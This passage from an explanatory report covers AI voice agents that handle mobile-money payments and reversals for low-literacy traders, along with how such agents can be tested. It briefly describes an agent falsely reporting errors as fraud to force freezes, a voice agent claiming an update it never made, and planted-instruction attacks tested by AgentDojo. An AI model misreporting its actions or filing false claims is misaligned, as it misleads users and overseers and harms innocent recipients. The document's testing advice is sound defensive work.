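The text route is the easiest for someone who can't write, because she only has to forward the whole receipt to 456, and the AI agent can find the right receipt for her. To use Zuri, customers have to read a privacy policy, choose from numbered menus, type or paste the transaction code and enter their PIN. The apps reverse only payments that the customer made herself in the same app. Safaricom doesn't explain in its instructions whether a payment sent by her AI agent counts as her own, so an operator needs to find out before launching the service.

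At 9:03 the agent forwards the receipt. Safaricom's system checks that the request is valid, that Peter has enough money and that his number is eligible, according to People Daily's *M-PESA transactions that are ineligible for reversal by Safaricom*, which gives a 24-hour deadline for this route. Safaricom then asks Peter for his consent and promises the trader an update within two hours.

If Peter agrees and still has the money, she gets it back that morning. But the instructions don't mention freezing the money while he decides, so he could withdraw it from a cash agent at 9:30. If he refuses, the sender may have to approach him directly or involve the police, according to People Daily's *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests* (2026).

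### Eleven days on Pix

Brazil's central bank has banks freeze the money first and examine the complaint afterwards. Its Special Return Mechanism (MED in Portuguese) lets a bank take money from fraud out of the recipient's account without the recipient's consent. The current rules, in Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, cover payments that the victim approved with her own password or fingerprint, as well as payments made under threat. A Brazilian trader who fell for a false refund could therefore use the mechanism, and would have 80 days to report the payment.

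| Time allowed | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes after the complaint, or 30 at most in 95 percent of cases | Her bank opens a recovery case |
| At once | The central bank's system traces the money and alerts the banks that received it, which freeze what they find |
| 7 days | Each of these banks decides whether its customer committed fraud |
| 72 hours | Her bank reviews the case and requests the money |
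| 6 hours for each bank | The banks return the money, one after another |

Her bank must open the case before it judges the complaint, and it can't demand a police report first. This suits a user who has trouble explaining herself, because the freeze doesn't depend on how well she tells her story. But if four banks hold parts of the money, the whole process can take 11 days, which is a long wait for a trader who needs that money to buy stock.

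The mechanism originally reached only the first account, so a fraudster could defeat it by moving the money on quickly. It has also traced money to later accounts since 11 May 2026, according to Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026). In an example from Banco Central do Brasil's slides, a fraudster spreads a victim's 1,000 reais over accounts at several institutions, and each institution now receives its own alert.

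Tracing doesn't bring back cash, and the rules protect an honest shop that sold the fraudster a phone. A bank that finds an empty account doesn't have to pay the victim out of its own funds.

The guide gives no recovery rate, so it is unclear how much tracing has helped. Demand for refunds is high. InfoMoney's *Brasil fechará 2026 com quase 39 milhões de contestações de Pix* (2026) reports a projection of nearly 39 million contested payments in 2026, or about one for every 2,000 Pix payments at the 2025 volume.

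### Mistakes that the Pix mechanism leaves out

The Brazilian mechanism would not help the trader recover her money from Peter. It excludes payers who chose the wrong recipient, paid twice by mistake or changed their minds. Only the recipient can return such a payment, and he has 90 days to do so if he wishes.

The rules do cover an operational failure by the payer's bank, such as sending a different amount than the customer ordered. The recipient's bank then has 48 hours to return whatever money is available, but it doesn't freeze the money beforehand.

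An AI agent's mistake could fall on either side of this line, depending on which company runs the agent, as under American law. If the user's bank runs the agent and the agent sends 5,000 instead of 500, the bank arguably failed to follow her order. If an outside company runs the agent, the bank correctly carried out an order for 5,000, and she may have no claim through the mechanism.

An agent built to recover as much money as possible might report every mistake as fraud, because fraud complaints trigger a freeze. If Peter's bank wrongly accepted such a complaint, it would record a fraud marker against his tax number, and his account could no longer send or receive Pix payments. A false report could also harm the user, because Pix allows only one fraud case per payment, even if her bank cancels the case. The agent should ask her, "Did somebody talk you into this payment, or did it go to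 the wrong person?" and file the complaint that fits her answer.

### A complaint in ordinary speech

The trader will dispute a payment in everyday words, such as "that was wrong", *nimekosea* (Swahili for "I've made a mistake"), "who is Peter?" or "my sister has nothing". The agent should treat any of these as a possible complaint and find the payment she means.

The agent asks, "Do you mean the 5,000 shillings that went to Peter Otieno at nine o'clock?" If the user says yes, code files the reversal immediately and attaches the receipt. The agent can ask any other questions later, but skipping this one would be risky because a misunderstanding could freeze a supplier's money.

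The agent then tells her what will happen: "I have asked Safaricom to get the money back. Peter has to agree, so I can't promise that it will work. I will call you at eleven. Your case number is four, one, seven, two." Brazilian banks already have to give customers a case number and a deadline in their apps and show the case's progress. The agent should also text her the number, so that a relative or cash agent can read it. The trader shouldn't have to remember the number, because the provider can find her case by her phone number.

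The AI agent calls at eleven even if there is no news, because Safaricom sends its own update by text, which she can't read. Fraudsters will imitate these calls. Safaricom's *Fake reversal instructions* warns of fraudsters who use a fake reversal to send a customer to the nearest cash agent, then pose as customer care to defraud that cash agent. The AI agent should therefore never ask for a PIN, a payment or a visit when it calls. For anything beyond a short update, it should ask her to ring the number she normally uses.

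#### Handing over to a person

Automated complaint handling works best when records are enough to resolve the complaint. India's UPI Help, an assistant from NPCI, lets users check a payment and lodge a complaint. A recorded phone message from the Reserve Bank of India tells callers that their bank will credit back the money from a failed payment within a set time. A computer can verify that a payment failed much more easily than it can establish what a user meant to say or persuade Peter to return the money.

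The AI agent should be able to file a complaint but never reject one, because it is also a poor judge of its own mistakes. If it misheard a user's order, it may mishear her complaint too, and its operator may have to pay if she is right.

A person should take over if the recipient refuses, if the agent fails twice to understand the user, or whenever the user asks. That person needs the full record, so that the user doesn't have to repeat her story, and should phone Peter in a language he speaks. The operator has to employ enough people for this. In Kenya, 25 percent of the survey respondents had struggled to reach customer care when they needed it.

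### Keeping the evidence together

The operator should store the recording of the user's order, the draft payment, the confirmation with her answer, and the order sent to the provider, all under one reference number. Comparing them shows where a mistake arose. If she said 500 and the draft has 5,000, the agent misheard her. If the draft has 500 and the provider received 5,000, the software changed the amount afterwards. If every record has 5,000, she ordered that amount.

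Ryt Bank discards the conversation when a session ends, which would make this comparison impossible. The remaining transaction record would show what the bank sent, but not what the user said.

Deleting conversations does protect people, though, because a thief could copy the voices of users and their customers from stored recordings. At Ryt Bank's volume of 80,000 transactions a month, an operator that kept recordings for three months, roughly long enough for a Pix complaint and its examination, would hold about 240,000. Even at the bank's error ceiling of 0.5 percent, only 1,200 of those would involve a faulty draft.

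A reasonable compromise is to delete the ordinary conversation after the session and store the four records separately, where staff could open them only after a complaint. Software would erase the records once the deadline for complaints had passed. The user could ask for earlier deletion after hearing that it would weaken a later claim.

The operator may also be tempted to edit a record that would cost it money. To guard against this, code can compute a hash of the file, a short string of characters that changes if the contents change, and send it to the provider with the payment. The provider can later check that the file is unchanged without having stored the user's voice.

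If the trader shares a phone with her husband and reports a transfer he made, he may answer the agent's call about it. The agent should say only that it has a message for her until she has proved who she is. Her PIN may not be enough, because he may know it. She should be able to choose another phone for updates, or collect them in person.

### When the payer is lying

Easy reversals also help people who want their money back after receiving what they paid for. Switch TV reports that passengers in Kenya paid their fares through M-PESA and then reversed the payments, leaving the crews short. The trader could also lose money if a customer takes a bag of onions and then claims to have paid by mistake. The right to refuse a reversal hurts her when Peter uses it, but it also protects her from such customers.

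In Brazil, a false fraud complaint can freeze a seller's money for days before anyone examines the complaint. If her bank believes it, she loses both the goods and the payment. *Como é a nova regra do Pix* (Diario de Pernambuco, 2026) reports that the central bank responded on 1 September 2026 by giving recipients 80 days instead of 30 to contest a return. The seller's bank may examine her objection before it opens a case, but the payer's complaint triggers a freeze at once. This favours the payer, but if banks waited to hear both sides before freezing the money, a real fraudster would have time to empty the account.

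Low-literacy sellers are at a particular disadvantage when a customer asks for money back, because a written notice may be their only warning. The AI agent should read the notice aloud to the seller as soon as it arrives, ask her what she sold, and send a recording of her answer to the provider before the deadline. The provider could also slow down customers who file many reversals, for example by having a person review the fourth fare that someone disputes in a month.

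## How can such an agent be tested before and after release?

An operator with good records can work out what went wrong with a single payment. To set limits and budget for refunds, it also needs to know how often its agent gets payments wrong and how often users like the trader notice the mistakes. Studies so far don't give those rates for low-literacy users. Public tests of AI agents measure some related abilities, but most simulate the customer with software.

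### Simulated customers

Many developers use the τ-bench ("tau-bench") family of tests from the AI company Sierra. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a hidden goal and talks to the agent, which has tools to read and change a database. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the correct result, so a polite agent that changed the wrong order still fails. This suits payments, where sending the money to the right place matters more than describing the transfer well.

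*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to find the bank's rules among 698 documents before it can act. For example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), code alone grades all but one of the tasks, so the scores hardly depend on another model's judgment.

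In March 2026 the best model completed 25.5 percent of the tasks in a single attempt. A later post from Sierra implies a best score of about 37 percent, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists a top score of 51.3 percent, for Qwen3.8 Max. The tasks take nine or ten tool calls on average and depend on complicated rules, while the trader's transfer to her sister takes only a few calls, so these scores don't mean that agents get half of all transfers wrong.

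One failure that does matter for the trader is accepting a customer's claim without checking it, which accounted for about 4 percent of the failures that Shi and colleagues analysed. In one task, a simulated customer claims that the bank has approved all her disputes, and many agents credit the money although the system shows a dispute still under review. An agent with this weakness would also fall for a false refund. An operator could adapt the task by having the simulated user insist that 2,850 shillings have arrived when the database shows no such payment.

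In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 business workflows. An agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task, but none if it breaks any of the task's safety rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent, but it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6 percent of the workflows. A payment test should be at least as strict, because nine correct payments don't make up for one sent to a stranger.

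### Attacks and confirmations

AgentDojo's banking tasks test agents against planted instructions. Zhang and colleagues count successful attacks, ordinary tasks completed, and tasks completed under attack. They assume that the user's own requests are harmless, so their test leaves out cases where a caller tells the trader what to say.

Developers also test whether their agents ask before taking consequential actions, usually by measuring how often they do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an early example of such a test, for an agent that can carry out tasks in a web browser. A high rate doesn't show that the question stated the right payment amount or that the user noticed an error. If an agent asks before 95 percent of wrong payments and users catch 60 percent of the errors they are asked about, confirmation stops 57 percent of the wrong payments.

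### The same tasks over the phone

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turned 278 tasks about shops, airlines and phone companies into spoken conversations. A text model completed 85 percent of the tasks. Three voice systems completed 31 to 51 percent when the caller had an American accent and the line was clear, and 26 to 38 percent with varied accents, background noise and interruptions.

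Accents affected some systems much more than others. On the shop tasks, varied accents alone reduced xAI's success rate from 48 to 30 percent but Google's only from 45 to 44 percent. An operator therefore can't assume that a result for one voice system applies to another.

Many of the failures would be serious in a payment service. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even after callers spelled them out, and one agent said it had updated an address when it had not. On average, OpenAI's system correctly ignored only 6 percent of coughs, murmurs and remarks to other people. At the trader's stall, such a system could take a "yes" said to a customer as approval for a payment.

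These systems came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so newer ones may do better. Barres, who helped develop the test, wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had taken about eight months to close most of the gap with text models that don't reason at length.

A better score would still reveal little about confirmation by voice. The simulated caller receives the agent's words as text, has a perfect memory and is more patient than a real person. The test therefore can't show whether the trader, while counting change, would notice if the agent said "fifty thousand" instead of "fifteen thousand". It also uses only synthetic speech in English.

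An agent could do well in all these tests and still fail a woman with little schooling who shares a phone with her husband and is on a call with a fraudster in a noisy market. The tests include only one of those conditions, the noise. Mao and colleagues propose an agenda for new tests of agents that handle money, but they focus on agents that pay without asking the user each time.

### Real people in Kenya, Nigeria and India

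Simulated customers are cheap and available at any hour, but they behave differently from people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria carry out shopping tasks from τ-bench by typing to an agent. They chose 18 tasks so that the agent's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50 percent.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Tasks completed |
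|---|---|
| United States, speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% |
| India | 46.2% |
| Nigeria | 43.7% |
| Kenya | 43.5% |
| United States, speakers of African American English | 41.0% |

The differences between countries could be due to chance, since each group had only about 40 people. But the simulation overestimated how well the agent would do on easy tasks with the Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian participants. Within the United States, the gap between the two dialects was statistically significant and grew with age. Among people aged 55 or over, the agent completed 52.1 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4 percent for speakers of African American English.

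The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 32.2 percent of tasks with simulated customers and 38.5 percent with Kenyan participants. This is the most worrying result for payments, because wrong details in a transfer could mean the wrong amount. All the participants considered themselves at least proficient in English, so the results could be worse for people who aren't.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulated customers to the user. A payment operator shouldn't dismiss such failures as the user's fault, because if users often leave out a detail or misunderstand a question, the agent has to cope with that.

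A larger American study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after comparing 451 people with 31 simulated customers on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers. People sent short messages, like the trader's "send money to my sister," and revealed details gradually, while the simulated customers tended to supply everything at once.

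Telling a model to play a trader who can't read may not make it a realistic stand-in for one. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like their participants, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Seshadri and colleagues tried a narrower change, asking simulated customers to be less polite, and this made them better stand-ins for some groups.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. They also asked participants whether the agent had succeeded. In 33 percent of the conversations the software had marked as successful, participants disagreed or thought the agent had only partly succeeded. An operator should therefore ask users as well as check the records. It can't rely on users alone, though, because the trader may not know that a payment went wrong until her sister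 calls.

### How many clean trials are enough?

If an agent gets 95 percent of payments right and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting eight payments in a row right is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. The trader makes about 300 payments a month. Even at 99 percent accuracy, she would have only a 5 percent chance of a month without a mistake. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the agent would have to make no more than one error in about 5,800 payments.

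An agent's errors often aren't independent. In the banking tests by Shi and colleagues, the most consistent system completed 24.7 percent of tasks in one attempt and 13.4 percent in all four attempts. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed only 0.4 percent in all four. The system could do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. A payment agent with the same pattern might work well for most users but repeatedly fail those with a certain accent.

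Proving that errors are rare takes many trials. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives roughly

*p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. Even a perfect result on the 2,000 test conversations that Chua and colleagues used would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 670.

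#### Fifty speakers, 30,000 recordings

A test with many trials can still miss a failure if the trials come from too few speakers. Suppose an operator collects 30,000 trials by having 50 randomly chosen people record 600 payment orders each, and the software always fails for 1 percent of users because of how they speak. There is a 61 percent chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 speakers is in that 1 percent, in which case the test would not detect the problem.

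With 300 speakers, the chance of missing that group falls to 5 percent, even if each speaker records only one order. Extra recordings from each person help testers find errors in amounts and names, but show little about how other people speak. For the same reason, testing 30,000 rewordings of "send 5,000 to my sister" shows little about how the agent handles a photographed bill.

Test cases also lose their value if developers have used them to build the agent. In December 2025, the Princeton ranking *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because that agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test. An operator should keep some recordings secret and replace them regularly.

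### From recordings to real money

The operator should expose users to greater possible harm only as evidence of the agent's safety improves. The agent should meet the example conditions below separately in each language.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | The agent drafts payments from recordings and can't send anything | At most 1 draft in 200 is wrong |
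| Wrong drafts | Participants with practice accounts hear some drafts that are wrong on purpose | Every literacy group catches at least 80 percent |
| Staged scams | Researchers try to trick participants who have agreed to this | The agent interrupts most scams and few genuine payments |
| Play money | Participants use the whole service in markets for several weeks | No payment goes out twice or without approval |
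| Small amounts | Participants send up to 200 shillings at a time | At most 1 payment in 1,000 is wrong |
| Wider release | The operator adds users and raises the limits gradually | Error rates don't rise with the limits |

If 1 draft in 200 is wrong and users catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, 1 payment in 1,000 will be wrong, which is the maximum error rate for the small-amounts stage. That rate is still too high for wide use by someone who makes 300 payments a month, so the operator should require a lower one before raising the payment limits much.

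The agent should be tested on recordings of people speaking in their own words, because some participants can't read a script and people speak differently when they read aloud. For example, a researcher can show the trader a picture of her sister and five banknotes and ask her to order the payment. The recordings should come from ordinary phones in real markets and include women, older people and migrants. μ-Bench, also on Barres' list of projects, tests transcription on 4,270 utterances from real customer calls in five locales. Developers can therefore test with real calls, though an operator would need many more recordings.

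To test whether users catch wrong drafts, the operator should make them rare and insert them at random points, sometimes after dozens of correct ones. If half the drafts are wrong, participants will listen much more carefully than they would at work. The operator should test wrong amounts separately from wrong recipients. If the true catch rate is about 60 percent, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 wrong drafts, ideally one per participant. Each literacy group needs its own sample.

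**Staged scams.** Participants could agree that researchers may contact them with genuine and false requests over the next month. This would make them more suspicious than usual, but less so than a warning just before the call would. A researcher might then claim to have sent a participant 2,850 shillings by mistake and ask for a refund from the practice account. Researchers should also make genuine requests, so that the operator can count how many of these the agent wrongly interrupts.

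When researchers test users with simulated scams, they should never ask for a real PIN, pretend that a child is ill or threaten arrest. They should explain each trick privately immediately afterwards, because people who fall for one may feel ashamed. To test how the agent responds to a violent husband or a shared phone, the operator should use actors, because staging this in a participant's home could start a real quarrel or reveal her secret PIN.

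Participants may check payments less carefully when the money is pretend, because they lose nothing if they miss a mistake. Researchers could give each person a small sum to keep, reduce it when they miss an error, and guarantee a minimum payment. They should also cut the network connection at random to check whether the agent makes duplicate payments.

In a trial with small payments, the operator should refund participants in full for every wrong payment, whoever made the mistake, because the total would be small. Even if 1 percent of 30,000 payments of 200 shillings went wrong, the refunds would cost at most 60,000 shillings, or about $460.

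The user should approve every payment until the wider release. Mao and colleagues distinguish agents that people supervise from those that pay independently within set rules, and evidence about supervised agents doesn't show that independent ones are safe. If the operator later lets the agent make small payments under a mandate, it should start again with low limits.

### What to count

An operator could report a high accuracy rate even though most of its weaker readers had stopped using the service. It needs several measures, chosen so that it is hard to improve one by making another worse.

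| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Wrong payments sent | Payments per 10,000 with a recipient or amount the user didn't intend, plus duplicates. Count payments to fraudsters separately |
| Errors caught | Share of wrong drafts that the user corrects or refuses |
| Genuine payments blocked | Share of genuine payments that the agent refuses, delays or makes so difficult that the user gives up |
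| Money recovered | Share of lost money returned within a day and within a month |
| Time taken | Minutes from the request to the result, including any help from a relative or cash agent |

The operator should report each of these measures by literacy group. If 90 percent of users have 1 wrong payment in 10,000 and the other 10 percent have 20, the average is only 2.9, which hides the higher rate in the smaller group. Years of schooling are a poor basis for the groups, because some people with little schooling handle numbers well. When users join, staff could instead ask volunteers to match two phone numbers, recognise a written name, compare two fees and find their balance. The operator should keep the results out of users' payment records so that nobody can use the results to refuse a loan.

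### Consent without a form

Participants in the study by Seshadri and colleagues consented by reading the instructions and choosing to continue. The trader can't consent by reading, so a researcher should explain the test in her language and ask her to say in her own words what might happen and how she can stop. She should be able to bring a friend, and refusing should not affect her access to the service.

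Seshadri and colleagues paid participants the same amount in every country and let them withdraw without penalty. An operator should do the same, and also pay for airtime and time away from the stall. Relatives and customers whose voices are recorded have not consented, so software should remove their speech wherever possible.

### When to stop a trial

The operator should decide before the trial what results would stop it, because it will be tempted to explain away bad results later. If the target is at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000, the operator could agree to pause the trial if it finds four or more wrong payments in the first 1,000. An agent that just meets the target would trigger this pause only about 2 percent of the time, while one with five times that error rate would trigger it about 73 percent of the time.

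The trial should stop at once if, for example, the agent sends a payment without approval, the agent follows a planted instruction, or someone threatens a participant because of the test. Someone outside the product team should have the power to stop the trial, preferably a person whose pay doesn't depend on the launch date. If a problem affects only Amharic speakers, the operator can pause the service in Amharic and continue elsewhere.

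### After release

Many users who lose money never complain, so an error rate based only on complaints would be too low. Each evening, the operator should call a random sample of consenting users and ask whom they paid and how much. The caller should wait for the answer before mentioning the recorded amount, and should never ask for a PIN. If 1,000 calls turned up no wrong payments, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3 in 1,000.

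When the operator confirms a wrong payment, it should record the software versions, the language, the type of error and whether the user recovered the money. It should then search for other payments with the same error and refund those users without waiting for them to complain. It should report serious incidents to the payment provider and the regulator within a fixed time, and record near misses in the same file. If operators also shared these reports, without names or recordings, a company could test its agent against an attack used elsewhere, such as a planted payment note, before an attacker tried it on that company's users.

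Every change to the language model, speech software or instructions requires new tests, even if the new version is better overall. The operator should lock the agent to a specific version of each so that a supplier can't change it without notice. Before switching, the operator can run the new version on copies of real requests from users who agreed to this, and compare the payments it drafts with the ones those users approved. The new version can't send money during this test.

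At Ryt Bank's volume of 80,000 transactions a month, this kind of comparison could cover 30,000 requests in about 11 days. Releasing the new version to 1 percent of users would cover only 800 transactions a month, so a month without errors would not rule out an error rate of nearly 4 in 1,000. But the comparison can't show whether users still catch wrong drafts after the agent's voice or wording changes, so the operator has to repeat the wrong-draft test with people after such a change.

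A small operator with 500 users who each make two payments a week would need 30 weeks to observe 30,000 payments. By then, its supplier may well have replaced the model. Sharing test recordings with other operators would help, and so would keeping the limits, the register check and the confirmation script in ordinary code. Because that code stays the same when the model changes, much of the evidence that it works remains valid.
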